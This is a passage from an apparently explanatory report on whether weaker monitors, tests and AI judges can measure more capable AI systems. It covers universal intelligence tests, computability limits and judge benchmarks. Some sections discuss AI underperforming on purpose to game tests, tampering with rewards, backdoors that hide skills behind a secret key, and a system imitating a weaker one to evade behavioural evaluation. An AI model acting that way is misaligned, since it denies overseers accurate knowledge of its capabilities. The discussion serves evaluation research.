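A system that shares a cell with Good and is four cells from Evil scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Random movement scores zero on average because the formula treats the two objects symmetrically. A system that finds Good and works out its movement pattern can follow it and score nearly 1 per step. Longer patterns make the environment more complex.

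The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment that the system hasn't met, with a complexity between the current level minus 1 and the current level. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
3. Let the system interact with the environment until the time is up, and record its average reward r.
4. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2.
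5. Multiply the time limit by 1.5.
6. Go back to step 2, unless someone stops the test. The score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

A system that earns 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10. If it then earns −0.5, it drops to level 7.5. The examiner can stop at any time because a running average is always available, and it becomes more reliable as the test goes on.

Step 4 also reduces what a system can gain by failing on purpose. If the level moved up and down in fixed steps, a system could get a reward of 1 in an easy environment, get just below 0 in the next so that the test lowered the level again, and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard environment. Step 4 instead multiplies the level by 1.5 after a reward of 1, and undoing this takes a reward of −2/3, so the same strategy averages only 1/6. The rule doesn't prevent a system from getting a low score on purpose by acting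 at random.

The test's treatment of time is less convincing. Each round lasts 50% longer than the one before, and a system that needs one second per action can do nothing in the first 35, so it scores 0 in each. Those rounds take less than three seconds in total, but they count toward the average and would still make up half of all rounds after about seven weeks of testing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe knew that speed would affect the score but expected its influence to fade in longer tests. They suggested also running a version that counts actions instead of seconds, which would reveal a system that is intelligent but slow. An examiner who knows roughly how fast the system is can start with a longer time limit.

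Complexity is an imperfect guide to difficulty, too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described an environment that is trivial unless the system takes one exact sequence of n actions, which leads to a very complicated part. The environment's complexity is high, but a system choosing randomly between two actions would reach the complicated part only once in 2ⁿ attempts on average, so the environment would be easy for almost every system.

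### Random programs as tasks

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left the experiments for later. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a simpler test and ran it. They let a computer write programs at random, bit by bit, and used each program as an environment. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the sampling favours short programs automatically and nobody has to calculate a complexity. The score is just the average reward over the N sampled programs:

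Υ̂(π) = (1/N) × (V̂₁ + V̂₂ + … + V̂_N),

where each V̂ is the total reward from a single trial.

This saves an enormous amount of computing. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, asked for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and graded each series by its complexity. According to Legg and Veness, establishing the complexity of a 15-symbol program for that test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Their own method doesn't establish complexity, because it uses the length of one program for each environment without checking whether a shorter one exists.

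They wrote their environments in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. Some programs never finish, and no method can always identify these in advance, so they discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. About 90% stayed within the limit. They ran each program twice, with all rewards reversed the second time, so that random behaviour would score zero.

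Legg and Veness tested six programs, mostly on 10,000 sampled environments each. One acted at random, and another tracked only the average reward of each action. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation. The most sophisticated was MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the six finished in the order the researchers had expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first because it learned more slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same. The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on how long the examiner lets them learn.

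The test ranked the six programs in the expected order, which is some evidence that it works. But the researchers could check the order only because they already knew which programs were better, and someone measuring a system beyond human ability has no known order to compare with. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. All six programs were also very weak by today's standards.

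The tasks are hard to interpret. Nearly 40% of the environments came from programs of 10 symbols or fewer, and the very shortest programs produced uninteresting ones. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The scoring program can score a system in these environments without anyone understanding them, but it is hard to say what success there implies about anything the system might do in the world.

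### Opponents of increasing size

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that Legg and Hutter's measure gives easy environments more weight than hard ones and counts rewards from the first step, whereas we let people learn before we judge them. He proposes scoring a system by the hardest level of environments it can pass after as much practice as it needs.

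Each environment in Hibbard's test is an opponent in a guessing game. In every round, the opponent and the examined system both choose 0 or 1, and the system wins if the choices match. The system passes if it wins every round from some point on. The opponents are finite-state machines, which are programs with a fixed number of internal states. An opponent's next move depends only on its current state and the system's last guess. Level m contains every opponent with at most m states. The four opponents at level 1 always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the system's last guess, or choose its opposite. A system's score is the highest level at which it passes against every opponent, and Hibbard breaks ties by how many rounds the systems needed.

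A program can pass any level by listing all the opponents at that level, predicting what the first one on the list would do, and crossing off each opponent whose behaviour doesn't match what it sees. Hibbard also proved that every finite system has some opponent that will defeat it, so in principle such a test can never saturate.

In practice, nobody could run this test beyond the lowest levels. An opponent with m states has (2m)^(2m) possible rule tables, which is 10 billion for five states and about 10²⁶ for ten, although many of these behave identically. The system has to beat them all, so passing against a random sample isn't enough. An examiner also can't observe that a system will "always" be right. If both players are finite machines, the game must eventually start to repeat. Each move depends on the player's own state and the other player's last guess, so this can take up to four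 times as many rounds as the product of their numbers of states. To know how long to wait, the examiner would need to know how many states the examined system has, and that number is astronomical for a large language model. The hardest opponents are also not simple, since Hibbard's method for building an unbeatable opponent requires it to simulate every system it is supposed to beat.

### Predictions instead of rewards

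Hibbard's game treats prediction as the core of intelligence but still counts a correct guess as a reward. Gamez dropped rewards altogether in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He argued that reward is a poor sign of intelligence in people, since beer and Netflix are rewarding and intelligent people often set themselves goals that they rarely achieve. A computer has no feelings that make one state better than another, so it makes no difference to the computer whether a variable is called "reward" or "punishment". A system that chooses its own goals could pick ones that are bound to come about, and a system that can change its own reward variable could raise it without doing anything. Rewards also mix up intelligence with strength. If two robots come up with the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out, only that one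 gets the reward.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The one about self-chosen goals doesn't affect Legg and Hutter's measure, because the environment determines the rewards. Tampering with the reward is a danger in any practical test, and examiners have to protect the score from it. The rock example matters if the aim is to measure intelligence itself, but someone measuring capability would give both robots a forklift to see what they can do with adequate tools.

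Gamez scores a system by how well it predicts its own future internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. He doesn't compare the predictions with the outside world, because a robot, a dog and a person in the same room perceive different things, and it would be unfair to mark the person down for failing to predict smells. Each prediction is a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which the examiner compares with the actual probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, using a standard formula called the Hellinger distance:

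H = √(½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The distance, H, is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and the prediction scores 1 − H. If a robot gives a probability of 0.8 to finding a wall ahead, and there always is one, the distance is about 0.32 and the prediction scores about 0.68. A robot that guesses 50–50 still scores about 0.46. Gamez recognised this flaw and suggested subtracting the score that random guessing would get.

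The examiner adds up these values over all the situations that the system can tell apart, then multiplies the total by the compressed length of the predictions divided by their original length. This gives less credit for easy predictions, which compress well. Another factor keeps a system from earning double credit in two nearly identical environments. It is close to one half for such a pair and close to 1 for two environments with little in common. Gamez calls the result crystallised intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence.

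Gamez tried the method on a simulated agent in several mazes. The agent had sensors for the square it was on and the squares in front and to either side. It could turn or jump forward, and it used its experience to predict what its sensors would show next. He first switched off its learning and had it try every movement in every location, which gave him the actual probabilities. He then switched learning back on and tracked both scores as the agent explored. This showed that a computer can calculate the scores in real time for a small system. The experiment used only one simple agent, so it didn't test whether the measure ranks different systems correctly.

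The method needs much more access than a reward-based test, because the examiner must read the system's internal states and decide which are predictions, which are the states being predicted, and which to ignore. Gamez admitted that there is no obvious right choice, since a computer's states could be its program variables, the contents of its memory chips or even its electromagnetic waves. For a language model, the next-word probabilities would be a natural choice of predictions, and using them would make his measure similar to perplexity. But those probabilities may not include much of what the model predicts about the results of its actions.

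A bad choice of states can also inflate the score. Gamez gave the example of a system that creates many counters, adds 1 to each at every step, and predicts their values perfectly. It would earn credit in every environment without learning anything about them. He suggested giving less weight to states that have little connection with the environment, but he hadn't tested this.

Gamez hoped that the measure would help with AI safety by identifying systems that might be a threat. He wrote that the machine learning systems of the time were superhuman in their own fields but harmless, because they scored very low on human psychology, the physical world and computer hacking. Laws might one day limit how much intelligence an AI system may have in particular environments. OpenAI's classification of Astra shows that his reassurance about hacking no longer holds, but a separate score for each field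 would be more useful to a regulator than a single number. Regulators would still need to know how accurately a system has to predict a computer network's behaviour before it can break into the network, which the maze experiment doesn't show.

### People against a simple learning program

Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do well on a universal test. Much of the human brain specialises in handling input from our senses, so they thought some machine learning programs might not be far behind us. Earlier C-test results were encouraging because people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but this only compared people with each other.

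Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a machine in 2011. According to Legg and Veness, the test environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewards and punishments moved between states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, an ordinary file compression program. People did no better than basic Q-learning, a simple program that fills in a table.

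This is a serious problem for the test's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to. By almost any ordinary standard, people are far more capable than a Q-learning program, which can't hold a conversation or plan a trip. If someone had used the human score as the threshold for an alarm, a program short enough to print on a page would have triggered it. IQ tests had failed in much the same way in 2003. In both cases, a score that distinguished between people, or was meant to, was little use for comparing people with a very different kind of system.

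Legg and Veness suspected that the environments caused this result, because their random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also pointed out that these small environments were far from Legg and Hutter's definition, which includes every computable environment. On this view, the definition could still be sound. However, the shortest random programs in Legg and Veness's own test don't look much more like human life, and Legg and Veness tested only artificial agents, so their results don't show that people would have outscored the algorithms on it.

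### Choosing the reference machine

Reward-based tests spare the examiner an answer key, since the environments hand out the rewards, but each method requires some other knowledge:

| Measure | What the examiner must know or choose | What they must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | The exact complexity of every environment | Rewards, without end |
| Anytime test | A stock of balanced, reward-sensitive environments with calculated complexities, and ideally the system's speed | Actions and response times |
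| Legg and Veness | A programming language, a step limit and a trial length | Actions |
| Hibbard | Every opponent up to the level tested, and the number of states in the system | Guesses |
| Gamez | Which internal states count as predictions, and the actual probabilities | Internal states, with learning switched on and off |

The first three methods also depend on the reference machine, because an environment that takes a long program in one language may be a single command in another. Legg and Hutter noted that switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose the earlier example with three environments used a different language, in which chess had a complexity of 2 bits and the single paying button 10. The chess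 program's score would rise to 0.25 and the simple learner's would fall to about 0.06, reversing their order.

Legg and Veness hoped a simple, natural language would avoid such results. Changing details of BF, such as the number of symbols it uses, did not alter their findings, but they tried no other language. They thought the best complex reference machine would resemble the real world, so that the test would present each challenge about as often as it arises in reality. Such a machine would be far harder to build, and its designers would have to put in the world knowledge that the formal definition had left out.

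An examiner who is worried about a specific capability can instead restrict the test to a relevant class of environments, such as simulated computer networks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allowed for this, but someone then has to work out the complexity of each environment in the class. They considered using ordinary games and found that complexity would be difficult to work out even for noughts and crosses, which takes about 40 rules to describe in a standard game description language. They suggested using the number of rules as a rough measure. By that measure, Go would probably rank as easier than chess because its rules are simpler, yet computers took almost two decades longer to beat the best human players at Go.

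## Limits in principle on measuring a more complex system

Several theorems in logic and computer science set limits on proving how complex an object is, predicting a program's behaviour from its code, or trusting all of another system's conclusions. A monitor that sets tasks and checks the answers doesn't have to do any of these, so the theorems don't rule out using a simple system to measure a more complex one. They do support the narrower conclusion that a monitor can show that a system has a capability far more easily than it can show that the system lacks one.

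### Proving that an object is complex

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that even lower bounds on it are almost always impossible to prove. His theorem concerns formal systems, sets of axioms and rules from which a program can list every theorem. Every formal system that proves only true statements has a limit L, and the system can't prove that any particular object's complexity is above L bits.

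To prove this, suppose the axioms, the rules and a program for searching through proofs take up 5,000 bits in total, and let L be 6,000.

1. The program goes through every proof in the system, from the shortest up.
2. When it finds a proof that some object has a complexity above 6,000 bits, it prints that object and stops.
3. Writing the number 6,000 into the program takes another 13 bits, so the program is about 5,013 bits long.
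4. If it ever printed an object, it would be a 5,013-bit description of something that has no description of 6,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof.

Yet almost every long object is more complex than this. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the possible sequences has a complexity below 999,980. The sequence's complexity is almost certainly far above the limit of 6,000, but the formal system can't prove that it is above the limit.

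The same argument applies to any program that reports lower bounds on complexity and never makes a mistake. So an infallible monitor can't certify that another system is much more complex than the monitor, which is about the closest mathematical result to the idea that a simple system can't measure a complex one.

But complexity is different from capability. The million coin tosses make a very complex file that can't do anything. The exhaustive chess program described earlier is short, but it would play perfectly if it had enough time. Adding a billion random numbers to a language model's file, without connecting them to anything, would make the file much more complex but the model no more capable.

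A model's complexity is at most the combined size of its file and the software that runs it. Chaitin's theorem makes a lower bound on complexity harder to prove, whereas for capability the upper bound is harder to establish.

### Predicting behaviour from code

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can read the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on what a program outputs for each input. The theorem covers all such properties except those that every program has or none has.

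*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI with an example that also works for capability. Suppose a monitor could read any program's code and tell whether the program can factor every whole number. Someone could then write a program that first runs the monitor on the program's own code. If the verdict is "can factor", the program never outputs anything. If the verdict is "can't factor", it factors whatever number it receives by trying every possible divisor. The monitor is wrong either way. The same method works for any other behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which proves the general theorem. A program built this way contains a full copy of the monitor, so it is always longer than the monitor.

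Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to assess. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses such results to argue against expecting a general procedure for certifying AI systems, but accepts that they describe the worst case and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

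The theorem does not apply to questions with a time limit. A monitor can find out whether a program factors a particular number within an hour by running it for an hour. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs have a fixed length, a monitor could in principle try them all. But even a 100-character prompt, at 8 bits per character, has about 10^241 possibilities, far too many to test. A model run in an open-ended loop, as AI agents are, may never stop unless the number of steps is limited.

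Sampling is another way to avoid the problem. A monitor that draws 1,000 tasks at random from a large collection can estimate a system's success rate on the whole collection to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin of error depends on the number of tasks, not on the system's complexity. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the estimate can be wrong and applies only to that collection.

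People can also build a limit into a system instead of trying to discover one. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs a checker on every output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. A filter that blocked correct factorisations would put an upper bound on what the filtered system could deliver, however capable the network behind it. But the bound covers only what the checker recognises, so a network that printed the factors backwards might bypass it.

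In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that considering only finite systems doesn't help for long. A system that rewrites itself could become a different finite system, and a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will still hold after a system next modifies itself.

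This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent certificate. Measuring capability is a more modest goal, because a measurement applies to one version of a system at one time, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying a fixed system at a single moment is possible in principle. The monitor can repeat the test after each change if the changes don't come faster than the tests. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be one. That may be true of a supervisor that has to verify everything the system could do, but the Lean kernel can check a proof from any system without being generally intelligent.

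### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

Samuel Alexander, a researcher at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, proved a theorem that compares two agents directly. It uses ordinals, which are numbers that continue past infinity. After the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω (omega), the smallest infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and eventually ω · 2, ω² and far larger ones. Every sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing must end. For instance, if a sequence starts at ω, the next term must be a whole number, and there are only finitely many ordinals below that.

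Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, represents ordinals by programs that print other programs:

| Program | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| Stop without printing anything | 0 |
| Print the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program for 1 | 2 |
| Print the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| Print the program for ω | ω + 1 |

A program is a "notation" if everything it prints is also a notation. Its ordinal is the smallest one above the ordinals of all the programs it prints. The ordinals that have a notation are called computable. To reach much larger ones, an agent must repeatedly find the pattern in the programs so far and write a new program whose ordinal is beyond that pattern, which Alexander thinks takes creativity and an ability to generalise. No agent can reach them all, because a program that printed every notation and nothing else would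 itself be a notation, so its ordinal would have to be larger than itself.

Alexander ranks an agent by the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it knows a notation for. His agents are highly idealised. They sit in an empty room forever and list what they know. Everything they know is true, and they know every logical consequence of what they know.

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives an informal proof that an agent X must rank above an agent Y if X knows Y's program and knows that Y's beliefs are true:

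1. Using Y's program, X writes a program P that prints every notation Y would ever list. X doesn't have to run P.
2. Since X knows that Y's beliefs are true, X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
3. X therefore knows that P is a notation too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one above all those Y knows, which is exactly Y's rank. X's rank has to be above every ordinal for which X knows a notation, so it is above Y's.

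For example, if Y knows notations for all the whole numbers and nothing higher, its rank is ω. P then prints notations for all the whole numbers, so X knows a notation for ω and ranks at least ω + 1.

A monitor that ranks no higher than the system it examines therefore can't know both the system's program and that all the system's beliefs are true. No agent of this kind can know both things about itself either.

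A monitor that tests behaviour doesn't need this kind of trust. The factoring program multiplies the factors to see whether they are right, which requires no assumptions about the examined system's beliefs. Such tests are useful because a real monitor can check a proof that it would never have found. Alexander's idealisation removes this advantage, because his agents already know every consequence of what they know and could never learn anything by checking a proof.

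Ordinals themselves would make a poor test for a weak monitor because there is no simple way to check a notation. X could confirm the notations it already knows, which would show that Y reaches some ordinal below X's own rank. If Y offered a notation for a higher ordinal, X couldn't tell whether it was correct.

The theorem also implies that an agent working alone can't create a higher-ranking agent whose program and truthfulness it knows. If each agent in a series created the next alone and with this knowledge, their ranks would keep falling, so the series would have to end. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, a nineteenth-century principle that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without occasionally crossing with others. Two agents could escape the limit by each writing half of a new agent and keeping that half secret. Neither would then know the whole program,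 so the new agent could outrank both.

None of this shows that AI developers or their models can't produce more capable models. Developers have a language model's program, but they don't know that all its beliefs are true, and some are plainly false. Alexander's rank also leaves out speed and practical skill. He notes that Y could be faster than X and better at solving problems despite ranking lower.

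### The claim that advanced AI is unmonitorable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear. He extends the claim to monitors that are themselves AI systems. In an earlier paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". One is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other is "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy said he was aiming for proofs, but most of his case against monitoring is of the second kind.

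The most relevant proof is by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that lets them change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. In one version, no efficient algorithm can find an input that reveals the backdoor without a secret key. Someone could use the same method to hide a skill that appears only when the prompt contains the key, and no practical amount of testing would find it. This is a strong argument against upper bounds on capability when the evaluator doesn't trust the developer. It doesn't affect lower bounds or show that such hidden skills arise in ordinary training.

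Yampolskiy also relies on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. Nobody has proved that advanced AI systems are like this in the respects that matter. Even if they are, testing a system runs it, so irreducibility mainly limits attempts to predict the result without testing.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case is empirical. He argues that new capabilities emerge unexpectedly as models grow, that AI systems act too fast for people to follow, that a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that a narrow monitor may lack the breadth to assess a general system. He writes that "by definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected", but we can't determine by definition which capabilities are emergent. He mentions research suggesting that smaller models already had weaker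 forms of some capabilities that seemed to appear suddenly, and replies that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for. He is right, but that is a reason to test for more capabilities.

The best reply to Yampolskiy is that his claim is about prediction. His definition of monitorability requires an observer to foresee a system's advanced capabilities for any input. An observer who fails to foresee some of them may still be able to measure many others once the system exists. Speed matters less for a test than for live supervision, because a monitor can record what the system does and score it later. Breadth matters less when a checker can use fixed rules to recognise success. Yampolskiy himself recommends continuous monitoring after release and complete logs of what a system does.

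Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that measuring a capability only after it exists may be too late. AI companies hope to see a weaker "precursor" capability before a dangerous one, which would give them time to prepare. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap between the two is longer than the time between tests. A single improvement, such as a better way of using tools, could produce both at once. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

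### What passing and failing can prove

Most of these arguments make it harder to establish an upper bound on a system's capability, but not a lower bound. This is largely because one success is enough for a lower bound, while an upper bound has to cover every prompt and tool that anyone might try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts only reliable success as a capability, but an evaluator who has seen one success can repeat the test to measure how reliable it is.

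Computer science has an exact version of this asymmetry. A monitor could run a program on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, and so on. If any input leads to an output that the checker accepts, the monitor will eventually find it. If there is no such input, the search never ends, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining that no such input exists.

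The difference can be large. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With Project Naptime, new software for using tools, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's capability on this test by a factor of 20.

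*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a related asymmetry from the evaluator's own limits. Suppose a monitor can hear differences of a semitone but nothing smaller. It plays notes and asks a singer to sing each one back, accepting any reply that sounds the same to it. A singer who can't tell C from C sharp has to give the same reply to both, so the monitor will catch the mistake if it plays both. A singer who hears quarter tones can also pass, so passing shows that a singer hears at least as finely as the monitor, but not how much more finely.

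A singer with perfect pitch can sing wrong notes on purpose, so failing this test shows worse hearing only if the singer is trying to pass. Mahran proves that if a system imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour can tell them apart, however good the evaluator is. Evidence that a system is trying therefore has to come from other methods, such as changing the model or looking inside it. The proof shows that such an imitation can exist, but it doesn't show that a real model could work out how the weaker system would answer every question. It also assumes that the systems carry nothing over from one question to the next.

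Mahran's limit applies to telling things apart, not to ability, and the two can differ widely. A tape recorder would pass the singing test without any musical skill. Conversely, a monitor can certify abilities it lacks, as the factoring program does.

Treating a pass as conclusive also assumes that the scoring is correct and that the system produced the answer itself instead of remembering it or getting it from someone else. Even then, the pass is conclusive only for that task. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating any score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. For example, a system that answers 60% of a random sample of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on the rest of the collection, but it may do much better or worse against a real network. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026)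 warns that benchmarks can overestimate capability because their tasks resemble those that suit current training methods.

*Open-World Evaluations* recommends letting people help an AI agent past irrelevant obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. In this report's terms, the result is a better lower bound, because agents could still achieve more with another set-up.

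Treating a failure as an upper bound on capability requires much stronger assumptions. The system has to be trying to succeed, the scorer must not have rejected correct answers, nobody can have a much better way of eliciting the capability, and the system must not gain new training or tools afterwards. The tasks also have to cover every route to the feared result.

Even if all this holds, the number of attempts limits what the evaluator can rule out. Suppose a system fails 300 independent attempts to break into a server. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 300 about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a system with a 0.5% chance would fail all 300 about 22% of the time, and an attacker who used it for 1,000 attempts could expect about five successes.

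Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle set a more limited upper bound, one that covers misuse by people. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's capabilities, they don't have to find everything it could do. They may have this advantage because they can use a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose much of the advantage if someone steals the model, and they may not have it over a government with its own experts. The argument also fails for a system that acts on its own behalf, because it might use abilities that no evaluator drew out.

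## Judges weaker than the system they grade

No fixed rule can decide whether a summary of a contract has kept the clauses that matter, or whether a plan for an experiment would work. When there are too many of these answers for people to read, an AI judge has to grade them, without the guarantees of a proof checker.

### Scores and comparisons

A judge can grade in two ways. In absolute scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

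Absolute scoring takes little computation because the judge reads each answer only once, but the scores tend to bunch near the top. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. The models' average scores for avoiding invented facts were all within 0.00225 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't mean the models were equally good. Absolute scores can also drop for the wrong reason. When models had to summarize several documents in 100 words, their scores for avoiding invented facts fell by about 5 points out of 10 because the judge treated missing details as invented ones.

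Fahimi and colleagues replaced the overall score with a checklist. A model first lists the facts, questions and named entities in the source text, and the judge looks for each one in the summary. On the contracts, the share of entity details that appeared in the summaries ranged from 14% to 46%, which separates the models clearly. But the researchers had no independent ranking to show that this wider spread reflects quality. The method also relies on a source text that contains everything a good answer needs, and a plan for an experiment has no such source.

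Pairwise comparison doesn't require a stable scale, so a judge can prefer one of two answers it would have scored the same. Its main weakness is that judges often favour an answer because of its position. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders and usually count the judge as right only if it picks the better answer both times. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time is right on a quarter of the pairs, and one that always picks the first answer is never right.

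### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Intuitively, a judge that can't answer a question can't grade answers to it either. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of judges on a version of this idea, assuming that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

JudgeBench takes questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question several times. JudgeBench keeps only the questions that GPT-4o answered both correctly and incorrectly, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one. The two answers in each of the 350 pairs have much the same style, so the judge can't go by style alone. In one pair, the answers calculate how much information a noisy channel can carry. The wrong answer applies a limit on the channel's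 output to the signal alone and gets 0.79 bits. The right answer accounts for the noise in the output and gets 0.5 bits.

Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. For GPT-4o, this is partly because Tan and colleagues kept exactly the questions on which it was unreliable. They acknowledge that this may make the test harder for GPT-4o than for other models. The answers also all come from one model that is now two years old, so the test doesn't have a weak judge grade a strong system. It does show that a fluent, well-informed judge can miss the one wrong step in a convincing answer.

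*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's ability to answer questions relates to its ability to judge answers. Eleven judges answered questions from 21 tasks, then decided whether the answers of three other, generally weaker models were correct. Judges that answered more questions correctly also tended to be better judges overall. On individual questions, however, answering correctly was only weakly correlated with judging correctly.

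They attribute this mainly to the judges' habit of accepting what they read. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, every judge accepted more answers than were actually right, by between 11 and 22 percentage points. Averaged over the 11 judges, the share of correct verdicts on this test was:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answered the question correctly | 94% | 62% |
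| The judge answered it incorrectly | 71% | 41% |

A judge's usefulness for measuring capability depends on how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones. Judges that had answered the question correctly accepted 94% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. Judges that had answered it incorrectly accepted 71% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones, a difference of about 12 points. For individual judges, the difference ranged from 36 to 70 points on questions they answered correctly and from 5 to 16 points on questions they answered incorrectly.

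These figures are stronger evidence of a link between answering and judging than the weak correlation is. Some of the difference may come from the questions. Those a judge gets wrong are probably harder for other models too, and wrong answers to hard questions may be more convincing. The practical result for a monitor is the same either way.

Suppose one system answers 20% of a set of questions correctly and another answers 80%. With the rates in the table, a judge that has the right answers would report 49% and 83%, while one that doesn't would report 61% and 69%. The second judge would still rank the two systems correctly if there were enough questions, but its score for the weaker system would be about three times the true figure, so that score can't serve as a lower bound on capability.

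Someone who knew the judge's error rates could correct the score, but the correction is very sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the judge accepted 60% of wrong answers instead of 59%, the weaker system's corrected score would change by about 6 points. Finding the error rates also requires items with trusted grades, and there is a proven limit on how much a weak judge can reduce the number needed. The rates would also have to hold for the system being graded, whose mistakes may be harder to spot than those of the models used to estimate the rates.

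Lin and colleagues also tried giving each judge its own answer as a reference while it graded. This raised the correlation between how well a judge answers questions and how well it grades by 0.35 on average, so people could choose a judge by its answering ability. When the judge is weaker than the examined system, this method probably does more harm than good. If the system is right and the judge is wrong, the judge would compare a correct answer with an incorrect reference, so it would tend to reject the answers that show the system's superior capability.

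Grading can take less ability than answering when the judge has a rule to apply, as a chess referee program or a proof checker does. A judge with neither a rule nor an answer key often has to work out the answer itself, and on such questions grading seems to take about as much ability as answering.

### Training judges on older models' answers

Training might make up for some of what a judge lacks. People can grade existing models' answers with an answer key and train a judge on the results. The judge would then have to grade the next, more capable model. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in mathematics.

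They divided language models into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. As in JudgeBench, each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They then trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. GPT-4o wrote sample judgements for each pair, and the answer key showed which reached the correct verdict. One training method taught the judge to imitate the correct judgements, another taught it to prefer them to the incorrect ones, and a third combined the two.

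The two smaller judges come from the weaker group, so they are graders of work above their own level. These are the results for one of them, Ministral-8B, after it learned to prefer correct judgements. The figures show how often it picked the right answer in both orders on problems it hadn't seen in training:

| | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8% | 29.1% |
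| Trained on weaker models' answers | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 57.2% | 59.2% |

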